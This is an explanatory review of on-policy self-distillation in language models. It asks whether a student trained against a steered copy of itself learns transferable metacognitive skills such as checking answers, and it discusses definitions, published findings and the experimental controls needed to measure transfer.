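# Can a language model learn transferable metacognitive skills by distilling reasoning techniques from a steered copy of itself?

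## Background: how a model can be its own teacher

Self-distillation trains a language model on the predictions of a copy of itself. The copy has the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but gets help, such as a worked solution in its prompt or an instruction to check each step. Training moves the model's predictions, made without that help, towards the copy's. Most of the research dates from 2026 and concerns mathematics, science questions and programming. Researchers still disagree about whether the method gives a model better general habits of problem solving or mainly better scores on problems like the ones it trained on.

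### Prediction, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The same process produces a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that many models write before their final answer.

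In some models, the user can turn the reasoning trace on or off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a single model on examples with and without a trace, with a short flag in the prompt to select the mode. In thinking mode, the model writes a long private trace before the visible solution, while in non-thinking mode any reasoning has to fit into the visible answer. Many self-distillation experiments use Qwen3 models, and the teacher and student can run in different modes.

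Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a set of example texts. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own attempts and rewards the good ones. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the usual baseline in this field, samples a group of attempts at one problem, marks each right or wrong, and makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, and a group provides no training signal if its attempts are all correct or all incorrect.

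Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small student on a large teacher's "soft targets". A soft target is the teacher's full probability distribution, so it contains more information than the correct label alone.

Matching two probability distributions requires a measure of how much they differ, and most papers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over every possible next token, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's, with each token weighted by the first model's probability. The result is zero if the two models agree and grows as they differ more. Suppose the teacher gives "check" 90 per cent and "so" 10 per cent, while the student gives each 50 per cent. The divergence is about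 0.37 with the teacher as the first model and about 0.51 with the student as the first.

The order matters because forward KL (teacher first) is large when the student gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL (student first) is large when the student gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) tested both, as well as mixtures of the two, and found that the best choice depended on the task.

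### Why the student should write the text

Agarwal and colleagues were mainly concerned with a mismatch between training and use. Earlier methods trained the student on a fixed set of texts, often written by the teacher, but in use a model continues its own text. An early mistake leads it into text unlike any it was trained on, where another mistake is more likely. To address this, they had the student write the text and the teacher supply its probabilities at each position. Training on the student's own text is called on-policy, and training on the teacher's text is called off-policy.

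Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation is like having someone grade each move the novice makes.

The same article shows how a larger teacher graded a real mistake by a small Qwen3 model. A puzzle asks how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan, and the answer is zero because they melt, but the small model treated it as arithmetic. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the preceding text. A token's score therefore measures how well it fits the text so far, by the teacher's estimate,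 not whether the solution is right.

On-policy distillation is now common. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with it. One reason is that it can take less compute than reinforcement learning. According to Qwen team figures cited by Thinking Machines Lab, on-policy distillation brought a model to 74.4 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to reach 67.6 per cent.

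### One step of self-distillation

In all of those cases the teacher is a separate and usually larger model. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, did without one. Their method, on-policy self-distillation or OPSD, works like this:

1. The student receives the bare problem, x, and writes an attempt, y.
2. The training program gives a copy of the model the same problem together with some extra material, z, and pastes the student's attempt after it. In OPSD, z is a verified worked solution.
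3. At every position in the attempt, the copy outputs its probabilities for the next token. It writes nothing of its own.
4. The program measures the divergence between the two sets of probabilities at each position, takes the average, and adjusts the student's weights to make that average smaller.

Written as a formula, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|} D\Big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,z,y_{<n}),\;p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\Big)\right]$$

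Here θ stands for the student's weights, |y| for the number of tokens in the attempt, and y<sub>&lt;n</sub> for the tokens before position n. D is a divergence such as forward KL. As written, the two terms inside D differ only in z. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed targets, because otherwise it could also reduce D by making the teacher ignore z. Zhao and colleagues froze the teacher at the model's starting weights; other versions let the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

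A copy of a model can act as its teacher when the copy is shown a solution, because following a solution is assumed to be easier than finding one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, measured the difference on a task where a model must pick the correct software call for a user's request. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42 per cent of the time on its own, and 100 per cent of the time with a demonstration for the same request in its prompt. The second figure overstates the teacher's ability, since the prompt contained a correct response. However, the researchers read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found the reasoning valid in every one, so it was doing more than copying.

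The help can also be much less than a solution. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote one that included n. They then added the feedback "Don't include n" to the prompt and had the same model, now acting as the teacher, score the original code again. Its probabilities dropped at the few tokens where the mistake was and barely changed elsewhere. GRPO would have penalized every token of that answer equally.

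### Four ways to steer the teacher

Anything that shifts the copy's predictions can serve as the steering. Four kinds appear in the literature:

- A solution in the prompt, as in OPSD. The demonstrations that Shenfeld and colleagues used belong here too. SDPO, the method of Hübotter and colleagues, uses an earlier successful attempt at the same problem if there is one, and otherwise feedback such as an error message.
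- An instruction. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, distilled system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, so that the model would behave as if the prompt were still there.
- A workflow, in which an outside program runs the model through several stages, for example planning and then solving. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) takes this route. Its training signal comes from text that the model writes inside the workflow, and not from a second scoring of the student's own tokens, so the formula above fits it only loosely.
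- A change to the activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Adding a fixed steering vector to them alters the predictions while the prompt and the weights stay as they were. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) builds its teacher from interventions of this kind.

A reference solution changes with every problem, but a standing instruction or a fixed steering vector can stay the same across the whole training set. When it does, it cannot contain the answer to any particular problem, so a teacher that uses one is useful for testing whether a student can learn a way of working from its teacher.

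### An answer, a trace or a technique

Suppose the student is solving the equation √(x + 6) = x. Squaring both sides gives x² − x − 6 = 0, which has the roots 3 and −2. Only 3 solves the original equation, because when x = −2 the left side is 2 and the right side is −2. The student has squared and factorised correctly and written "x = 3 or x = −2". What should it write next?

If the teacher's prompt contains just the answer, "x = 3", the teacher will give lower probability to any sentence that accepts −2. The student can match those probabilities by dropping −2 without a reason. If the prompt contains a full trace, the teacher will favour the wording and order of that solution, including the line that rejects −2. The prompt might instead contain only a technique, "Squaring can create false roots, so put each candidate back into the original equation." This mentions neither 3 nor −2. The teacher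 should then favour words that begin a check.

The difference shows on the next problem, √(3x − 2) = x, where squaring gives the roots 1 and 2 and both are correct. A student that has learned to discard a root will get this wrong, while one that substitutes both candidates will get it right. The second student would also catch the false root of ln x + ln(x − 1) = ln 2, even though solving it involves no squaring.

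*B-OPSD* (2026) tries something close to the technique version. For each training problem, a model writes a "problem brief" with relevant principles, likely pitfalls, conditions to verify and ways to check the result. This brief replaces the reference solution in the teacher's prompt. Nobody verifies the briefs, so some may be wrong. Each brief is also specific to one problem, and a detailed enough list of pitfalls comes close to a solution.

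Knowing what is in the teacher's prompt doesn't tell us what the student learns, either. A teacher given only "x = 3" may well favour a check too, because checking is the natural way to choose between two candidates. OPSD's teacher prompt, as reproduced in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), includes both a solution and advice to "explore different approaches" and not be afraid to backtrack. A gain from that teacher could come from the solution, the advice, or both.

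### Where the idea came from

The oldest part of the method is the use of extra information that is available only during training. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, named this learning using privileged information. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, give the example of a classifier that must tell from a biopsy image whether tissue is cancerous. The training images also come with an oncologist's written reports. They proposed training a teacher on the reports, then training a student on the images to match the teacher's soft predictions. This approach already contains most of the later method, apart from the language model.

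Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, added the idea that a model could learn from a better-organised version of itself. In their method, called iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model and combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer, and the cycle repeats. They tested this on five toy problems, such as finding distances in a graph, using a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as it did from the true answers. They expected that the trained model would generally not follow the decomposition used to produce its training data, and saw this as an advantage because solving a problem whole is often more efficient. But it also means that a model can learn to reproduce a technique's results without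 learning the technique, which is a risk for anyone hoping to teach decomposition itself.

*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) traces distillation from a prompted copy, or context distillation, to Askell and colleagues (2021) and to *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022). Snell and colleagues gave a model full task instructions, let it write answers, and trained the same model to produce those answers without the instructions. On ten language tasks, its score for overlap with reference texts rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. In another experiment, the teacher worked through eight-digit additions step by step, and the researchers removed the steps and trained the student only on the final sums, so they distilled answers, in the terms of the algebra example.

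Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023) explicitly set out to teach technique in *Orca 2*. They noticed that GPT-4's success at putting a jumbled five-sentence story in order depended on its instructions. Of four prompts they show, only a detailed one that began with the theme and the causal links produced the correct order. So they wrote strategy instructions for each type of task, collected GPT-4's responses, and trained smaller LLaMA 2 models on them with the strategy replaced by a generic message about being a cautious assistant. They called this prompt erasing. Without the strategy, the student would have to learn which approach a task calls for as well as how to carry it out.

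The 13-billion-parameter Orca 2 scored 47.5 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the same-sized chat version of LLaMA 2 on an average of reasoning benchmarks. But GPT-4 was a far stronger model than its students, so the gain reflects both GPT-4's general ability and whatever the erased strategies contributed. *Better Teachers Make Better Students*, a summary of the work in the newsletter The Batch, ended by suggesting that a model might improve its own output in a similar way.

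OPSD, SDPO and the demonstration method of Shenfeld and colleagues all date from January 2026. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the three as concurrent and independent, though "independent" is a slight overstatement because Shenfeld and Hübotter are authors on each other's papers. All three methods train a model on-policy with a copy of itself as the teacher. In their first versions, the copy had a solution, a demonstration or feedback tied to the particular problem. By November, *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) had kept OPSD's loss but replaced the reference solution with context that the model builds for itself.

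## What counts as a metacognitive skill in a language model

A metacognitive skill is the ability to monitor one's own problem solving and change course because of what the monitoring shows. For example, a model solving an equation might notice that squaring both sides could have added a false root, and for that reason put each candidate root back into the original equation. Checking the roots this way is only a technique, which a model can carry out correctly when its prompt tells it to, without monitoring anything.

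### Two accounts from psychology

The psychologist John Flavell published an influential account of metacognition in 1979. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, translate it into an algorithm with four interacting parts: goals, strategies, knowledge about thinking, and passing experiences such as the sense that a problem is hard. The knowledge can be about oneself ("I often drop minus signs"), a task, or a strategy. A feeling of difficulty brings some of this knowledge to mind, and the person picks a strategy. The result may produce a new feeling, such as that the answer seems implausible, and the cycle starts again. Psychologists now usually call the planning and evaluating in this cycle metacognitive regulation.

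Oh and Gobet point out that Flavell accepted that experience can revise a person's knowledge about thinking, but didn't specify how a failed strategy changes what the person knows about that strategy. This gap matters for anyone who wants to train metacognitive skills.

Nelson and Narens, writing about memory in 1990, divided thinking into two levels. The object level does the work, such as searching memory for a name, and the meta level tracks and supervises that work. Monitoring carries information up to the meta level, and control carries decisions back down, such as whether to keep searching or give up. Monitoring and control are logically independent, so someone can know that an answer is doubtful and give it anyway.

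Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, also found some monitoring but little control in nine language models. They asked each model to rate its chance of success before solving a problem, and to rate its answer afterwards. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently lengthen or shorten their reasoning when their ratings were low.

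The researchers then supplied the control from outside the model. They fitted a small classifier on 100 separate problems to use both ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or have the model try again. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 48.3 to 56.9 per cent on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning. The model made 2.4 attempts per question on average, so extra computation explains part of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because making four attempts every time and combining them used nearly twice as much computation and reached only 53.7 per cent. But the classifier decides when to retry, and for the model to have the skill itself, that decision has to come from its own weights.

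### Four working definitions

Research on language models uses the word more loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds no agreed definition. Often "metacognition" just means that a model reviews and revises its output. Most of the relevant experiments use one of four working definitions.

**A catalogue of named skills.** Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, had GPT-4 name the skill needed to solve each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. It produced about 5,000 labels, some of which fitted hardly any other problem, and then merged them into 117. Given a new problem, the model picked a label from the list and received solved examples with the same label. GPT-4 scored 53.9 per cent this way, compared with 50.3 per cent when the examples matched only the broad topic, such as algebra.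 The labels are therefore useful, but they mostly name subject matter, such as "percentage calculation" and "linear equations" in the list for grade-school problems. Recognising that a problem requires percentages is knowledge about a task, in Flavell's terms, and it won't help a model notice that it has made a mistake.

Some researchers study visible behaviours by labelling what each piece of a reasoning trace does. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses eight kinds of step and fourteen kinds of link between steps. These include links for verifying an earlier step, backtracking to another plan, and breaking a plan into subgoals. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) has a category of "meta-cognitive controls" that includes selecting a strategy and adjusting goals. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) separates reviewing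 one's steps for errors from changing the overall strategy. In its example of a strategy change, a model writes that it is stuck and should "consult an official solution", which a model can't do without tools.

**Counting reconsideration markers**, such as the word "wait", takes little effort and is easy to repeat. But *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) warns that these words often appear without any change of strategy. *FoE* (2026) uses a somewhat better unit, an unbroken stretch of text in which the model explicitly checks or doubts itself, as judged by another model.

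**Self-assessment that guides action** is the definition closest to Nelson and Narens's, and the nine models that Cao and colleagues tested did not meet it. It is also the hardest to test because it requires evidence of both monitoring and control, and benchmarks of self-assessment usually cover only monitoring.

### Hard cases and a standard

The table shows which of these definitions would accept four awkward cases as metacognition.

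| What the model does | Named skills | Visible behaviours | Marker counts | Self-assessment that guides action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "let me check" and repeats the same step | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checks every line, whether or not it is in doubt | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decomposes a problem only when told to | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Corrects itself without saying so | No | No | No | Yes, if it detected the error |

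Models do write empty checks. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested how much individual steps affect a model's answer. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They then repeated the test with the earlier steps altered too, because a step that is redundant when the earlier steps are right might still matter when they are wrong. In one of their examples, the earlier numbers are wrong and the self-check is right, but the model still gives the wrong answer. On MATH, more than 30 per cent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60 per cent of those by Qwen3.6-35B had almost no effect. Most of these were ordinary calculations, but some were self-checks.

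Over many problems, a metacognitive skill should therefore turn wrong answers into right ones more often than the reverse, and accuracy should drop if the model is prevented from using it. An individual check may still be worth doing even if it confirms a correct answer and so changes nothing.

Monitoring shows up in how the lines a model checks differ from the lines it leaves alone. A model that checks every line might pass the test above, but a ten-line program could produce the same behaviour by inserting "let me check" after each line break, and nobody would credit the program with monitoring.

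A model that decomposes problems only when told to has the technique, but it relies on the instruction instead of monitoring for when to use it. A steered teacher relies on the steering in the same way. The important question for self-distillation is whether the student decomposes problems without being told or steered to.

Any definition based on wording can miss silent corrections, such as when a trace contains "4 × 6 = 22" but the next line carries on with 24. Lee and colleagues found that, in reasoning models, 6 per cent of wrong steps fed into a final answer that was still right. Some of these may be silent corrections, and others may be errors that didn't affect the answer. Either way, a standard can't require the model to announce its checks, and a student that stops writing "wait" after training hasn't necessarily stopped checking.

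These cases, together with the subject-bound labels in the skill catalogue, suggest four conditions for a metacognitive skill:

1. It works in more than one subject.
2. The model uses it when it needs it, and mostly leaves it out otherwise.
3. It changes the outcome.
4. It appears without a prompt that asks for it.

The requirement that a skill work across subjects is demanding even for people. Psychologists have long disputed whether human metacognition is one general ability or a set of domain-specific abilities. Liu and colleagues cite early evidence that the quality of a language model's confidence judgements varies by domain. A model might well check its algebra sensibly but its chemistry badly, so transfer is likely to be a matter of degree.

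### Knowing a strategy, choosing it and carrying it out

A model can fail to use a strategy for three different reasons. For example, solving ln x + ln(x − 1) = ln 2 algebraically gives x = 2 and x = −1, but −1 is impossible because a negative number has no real logarithm. A model could accept −1 for any of the three reasons. It might not know that rearranging an equation can create false roots. It might know this, and explain it well if asked, but not think of it here because nothing has been squared. Or it might decide to substitute both candidates and then make an arithmetic mistake.

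Psychologists similarly distinguish between knowing facts about one's own thinking, knowing how to apply a strategy, and knowing when and why to use it. A model needs the third kind, which they call conditional knowledge, to choose strategies well.

*Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) builds the separation into a workflow based on Flavell's model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first rates a problem's difficulty, then picks a strategy from the grade-school skill list of Didolkar and colleagues, and then solves the problem with a token allowance that grows with the difficulty rating. It then scores its own solution and starts again if the average score is below 0.85, for at most three rounds. The workflow got 75.4 per cent of 659 grade-school problems right, compared with 68.4 per cent for Self-Refine, a method that critiques and revises without assessing the problem first. It needed 1.3 attempts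 rather than 2.0, but took about 38 per cent longer. This was a single run with one model, and several things changed at once, so the result can't show that choosing a strategy helped. The workflow also prompted every stage, so the model didn't meet the condition of acting unprompted.

In work by Qin and colleagues, which Oh also cites, models with only half a billion parameters reliably identified a solution plan, but carrying it out required much larger models. If this holds generally, small student models may gain more from practice in carrying out plans than from being taught what to do.

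The distinction matters for distillation because a teacher whose prompt names the strategy only has to carry it out, while the student also has to choose it, as Orca 2 had to under prompt erasing. A student could become much better at substituting candidates into equations without getting any better at recognising when to do so. Its scores would rise on problems like those in the training set, where substitution is usually the right move, but might fall on others.

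### How often written reflection changes the answer

Several recent studies have found that a model's written second thoughts rarely make a difference, though how often they do depends heavily on where in the trace the researchers looked.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what reasoning models do after first reaching an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another model to find every point where a trace proposed an answer. More than 90 per cent of the reflections between one proposed answer and the next left the answer unchanged. In most cases, less than 2 per cent changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

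However, "confirming" can mean keeping a right answer, as a good check should, or keeping a wrong one, which is a failure. A model that is nearly always right the first time will have few corrections to make, however well it checks. The gain is also small but not negligible, since stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer lowered its average accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 per cent, which is about a quarter more wrong answers.

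In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 judge whole traces step by step. They separated "rethinks", in which a model changes its approach, from "rechecks", in which it verifies something it has already derived. Reflective steps often made up about a third of a trace or more, and 85 to 95 per cent of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result. They then interrupted rechecks that resembled past ones that had found no errors. This cut token use by up to 20 per cent at about the same accuracy, so many of those checks were unnecessary.

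Both studies also found more reflection on easier problems. Long and colleagues found that reflective steps took up the largest share of the trace on MATH500, the easier set, and a smaller share on the AIME competition. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models check their work when checking is needed.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for something rarer, a change of strategy partway through a trace. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and labelled more than a million traces. About 6 per cent contained a shift. For the smallest model, traces with a shift were right 2.6 per cent of the time and traces without one 16.4 per cent.

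That comparison is misleading because more than four-fifths of the smallest model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a shift. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14 per cent with a shift and 33 per cent without, and comparing attempts at the same problem shrinks the gap to about 8 points. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing course does harm, because a model may change course when an attempt is already going badly.

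Their intervention is more informative. They ran each problem a second time with an added sentence telling the model to reconsider. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent, with about 50,600 answers going from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The gains were larger where the model had been uncertain. These models could benefit from reconsidering, but they rarely did it usefully unless told to.

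The best evidence on the other side comes from checks made in the middle of a solution. Lee and colleagues counted about 19 of these per trace, compared with 6 checks of a finished answer. When a check led the model to explicitly contradict an earlier step, the original step was correct 64 per cent of the time and its replacement 84 per cent. The corrections therefore helped on balance, though many must have replaced steps that were already right. The model's expressions of doubt were also informative. Steps were correct 78 per cent of the time when its comments on them were approving, 66 per cent when they sounded unsure, and 46 per cent when they sounded negative.

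These results conflict less than they first appear to. Kang and colleagues started counting at the first proposed answer, so any error the model caught before that point would show up in their data as a better first answer. The evidence against reflection is much stronger for rechecking a finished answer than for checking along the way.

Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on traces cut off after either one or six proposed answers, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Training on the longer traces gave accuracy about 4 points higher, but only 0.3 points of that came from later reflection, and the rest came from better first answers. When they varied the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from none to all, the chance that a right answer would follow a wrong one stayed at around 5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.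 In distillation, a student's accuracy can therefore rise after training on traces full of checking, without the student getting any better at correcting wrong answers.

### Is "metacognition" too strong a word?

Some researchers object to using the word "metacognition" for language models at all. They argue that a model predicts the next token, and because its training data is full of people writing "wait, that can't be right", it would produce such phrases whether or not it was monitoring anything. On this view, calling the output metacognition mistakes a description of thinking for thinking itself. The empty checks that Zhao, Sun and colleagues found show that the worry is justified in at least some cases.

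Metacognition is usually defined by function, as one process tracking the state of another and altering its course. Liu and colleagues point out that it doesn't require consciousness, and that even in people it can operate without awareness or introspection. They mention a similar definition by Fleig-Goldstein, under which a system must maintain its performance by changing strategy when the demands of the task change, in cases where it would otherwise do worse, and there must be observable signs that it did so. A model that only imitates expressions of self-doubt would not meet this definition.

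A functional account of metacognition leaves open what, if anything, the model experiences and whether its mechanism resembles the human one. It is also stricter than some uses of the word, because a trace can be full of careful-sounding reflection and still not qualify. For a student trained by self-distillation, the test is whether it now catches errors it used to miss, without being told to look for them.

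## How transfer would be measured

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can learn to check its answers by imitating a copy of itself that is instructed to do so. They could train a student on algebra problems, with a teacher whose prompt always contains the sentence "Put each candidate answer back into the original problem." The student would never see that sentence, in training or in testing. They would then test the student on algebra and on something different, such as finding bugs in programs. They would also train comparison students from the same starting model, with teachers that have no such instruction or a useless one. Most published experiments leave out some of these parts, which limits what researchers can conclude from them.

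### Distances of transfer

A test can be closer to the training problems or further from them. Roughly from near to far, the distances are:

1. New test cases for the same problem. This distance matters mostly in programming, where a grader runs the student's code on inputs with known outputs. The student has practised the problem and only the inputs are new.
2. New problems of the same kind, such as other equations with square roots.
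3. Harder problems, such as competition algebra after school algebra.
4. Another subject, such as chemistry, where the student still works towards one checkable answer.
5. Another kind of task, such as finding the fault in someone else's program or deciding when to look something up.

A model can pass new test cases without being able to solve new problems. Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO to train a model on every problem in LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, with half of each problem's test cases removed, and then scored it on the full set of tests. Code that passes the visible tests is usually correct, so the model can pass the hidden ones by reproducing a solution it learned in training. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* describes a rerun that kept half of the problems out of training. SDPO's gains mostly carried over to the hidden test cases, but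 not to the new problems.

Psychologists have disagreed for a century about whether people apply what they learn to distant situations. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blamed much of the confusion on researchers who did not specify what "distant" meant. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions. Six describe the context: subject, physical setting, time elapsed, purpose, social setting and format. Three describe what transfers: how general the learned skill is; whether it changes speed, accuracy or approach; and how much the learner has to remember unaided. They concluded that a single effect size for far transfer makes little sense.

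Physical setting doesn't apply to a language model, but most of the other dimensions have a counterpart. If a student model trains on open-ended algebra and then takes a multiple-choice chemistry test, both the subject and the format have changed, and a poor score could come from either. The demand on memory is especially relevant to self-distillation, because the student has to choose the technique as well as carry it out. In that respect, an algebra test without an instruction to use the technique may be further from training than a chemistry test with one.

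*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that SDPO interfered most with tasks that partly resembled its training tasks, while distant tasks were relatively unaffected or even improved. An experiment with only one very near test and one very far test could therefore miss the harm to tasks in between.

### Comparison students

Beating the starting model is weak evidence of transfer, because training without steering can also produce a large gain. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-30B-Instruct write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs, then fine-tuned the model on the rest without checking whether the solutions worked. Its score on LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 42.4 to 55.3 per cent.

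They explain the gain through the sampling settings, which cut off unlikely tokens when the model wrote its training data. Fine-tuning on that data made the model less likely to produce stray tokens where only one continuation was right, but left it some variety where several approaches were possible. Changing the original model's sampling temperature without training brought its score to 43.5 per cent at best. If the teacher had been steered, researchers could easily have mistakenly credited the steering with all 12.9 points.

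The most important comparison is therefore with **an unsteered teacher** that has the same weights and settings as the steered one, but no instruction, solution or steering vector. However, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* that if the teacher and the student start with the same weights, prompt, mode and temperature, their predictions are identical and the loss is zero. The student then learns nothing, and the control is just the starting model.

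In the original OPSD experiments, however, the teacher ran in thinking mode and the student did not, so the student could still learn from a teacher without the solution. The control has to keep that difference and remove only the solution. Otherwise, gains from imitating a thinking-mode teacher would look like gains from the solution.

**A solution to a different problem** keeps the length and general appearance of the teacher's prompt but removes the information about the problem at hand. If the gain remains, the student didn't need the right solution. This control can mislead researchers looking for techniques, because a worked solution to another algebra problem may still show how to check a root. Equal gains would therefore be evidence only against the transfer of answers, not habits. For a teacher with a standing instruction, a better control is an irrelevant instruction of the same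 length, perhaps about punctuation.

The experiment should compare steered teachers with control teachers that have a random vector of equal size added at the same layer. Any large enough change to the activations will alter the predictions, and a student might benefit from the disturbance itself, for example because its attempts become more varied. The experiment should include several random vectors, since any one could be unusually helpful or harmful.

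Response length is another rival explanation, since a longer response gives the model more computation. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, thinking-mode teachers made their Qwen3 students' ordinary responses 2.7 to 5.8 times as long. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that the Qwen students that were best at answering directly also wrote longer responses, and that grading only the first 4,000 or so tokens reversed the ranking. Matching lengths with a strict limit could cut out real checks, which also take tokens. It is fairer to report accuracy at several limits and see whether the technique student leads at all of them.

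**Reinforcement learning on the same problems** measures how much the model improves from practice without a teacher. This baseline needs to run long enough, because stopping early can reverse the comparison. On the training problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO was ahead of GRPO after 80 steps on the two Qwen3 models, but GRPO overtook it at around step 160.

Research on brain training for people shows how much controls can matter. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined meta-analyses of memory exercises, video games, music and chess lessons. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations when they included every kind of control group and didn't correct for publication bias. When they corrected for that bias and kept only studies whose control group also did some activity, the effect was zero, though improvements on closely related tasks remained.

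Even an active control group may differ from the trained group in many ways. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* covers 19 trials with healthy older adults. Nine had an active control, but none used a game that matched the training in everything except the ingredient being tested. This kind of control is much easier with a language model because researchers can copy the model exactly and delete one sentence from the teacher's prompt.

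### The attributable gain

The comparison with an unsteered teacher gives a simple measure. The attributable gain is the score of the steered teacher's student minus the score of the unsteered teacher's student, on the same test:

$$G_d = s_d(\text{student of steered teacher}) - s_d(\text{student of unsteered teacher})$$

Here *d* is the domain of the test and *s* is accuracy. When *d* is outside the training domain, *G* measures attributable transfer. The following figures are invented:

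| | Home domain | Another domain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 30 |
| Student of the unsteered teacher | 46 | 31 |
| Student of the technique teacher | 50 | 31 |
| Raw gain of the technique student | 10 | 1 |
| Attributable gain | 4 | 0 |

The student trained on the technique gained 10 points in the training domain, but 6 of those came from distillation itself rather than the technique. In the other domain it gained one point, the same as the student whose teacher used no technique, so the transfer attributable to the technique is zero.

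A zero like this could mean that the student failed to carry the technique over or that the technique doesn't help in the other domain. To find out which, the researchers should put the technique in the starting model's prompt and test that model in the other domain. If its score rises from 30 to 36, the technique is useful there and the student failed to carry it over. If the score stays at 30, there was no benefit to carry over, and the experiment provides little evidence about transfer.

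The raw gain is still worth reporting, because the attributable gain can be positive even when training makes the student worse. Zhang, Chow and colleagues trained two copies of SmolLM3-3B, one with full reasoning traces in the teacher's prompt and one without. After 100 steps both students were worse than the starting model, but the one whose teacher had the traces had declined less, so its attributable gain was positive.

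### Average accuracy and success in any of k attempts

Most papers report average accuracy over repeated attempts, often under a name such as "avg@12". Others report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in five, and training raises that to three in five. Average accuracy on the problem rises from 20 to 60 per cent, but the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises only from 83 to nearly 100 per cent. If the model never solves a problem, both measures stay at zero.

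Researchers compare average accuracy with pass@k to separate elicitation from new ability. If average accuracy rises while pass@k stays flat at a large k, training has probably made existing successes more frequent. In the Apple study by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter model's pass@5 rose from 53.5 to 71.6 per cent, a bigger rise than in its single-attempt score. That suggests the model kept or increased its variety of approaches, but a k of 5 is too small to establish new ability, because the original model might have reached the same solutions with fifty attempts.

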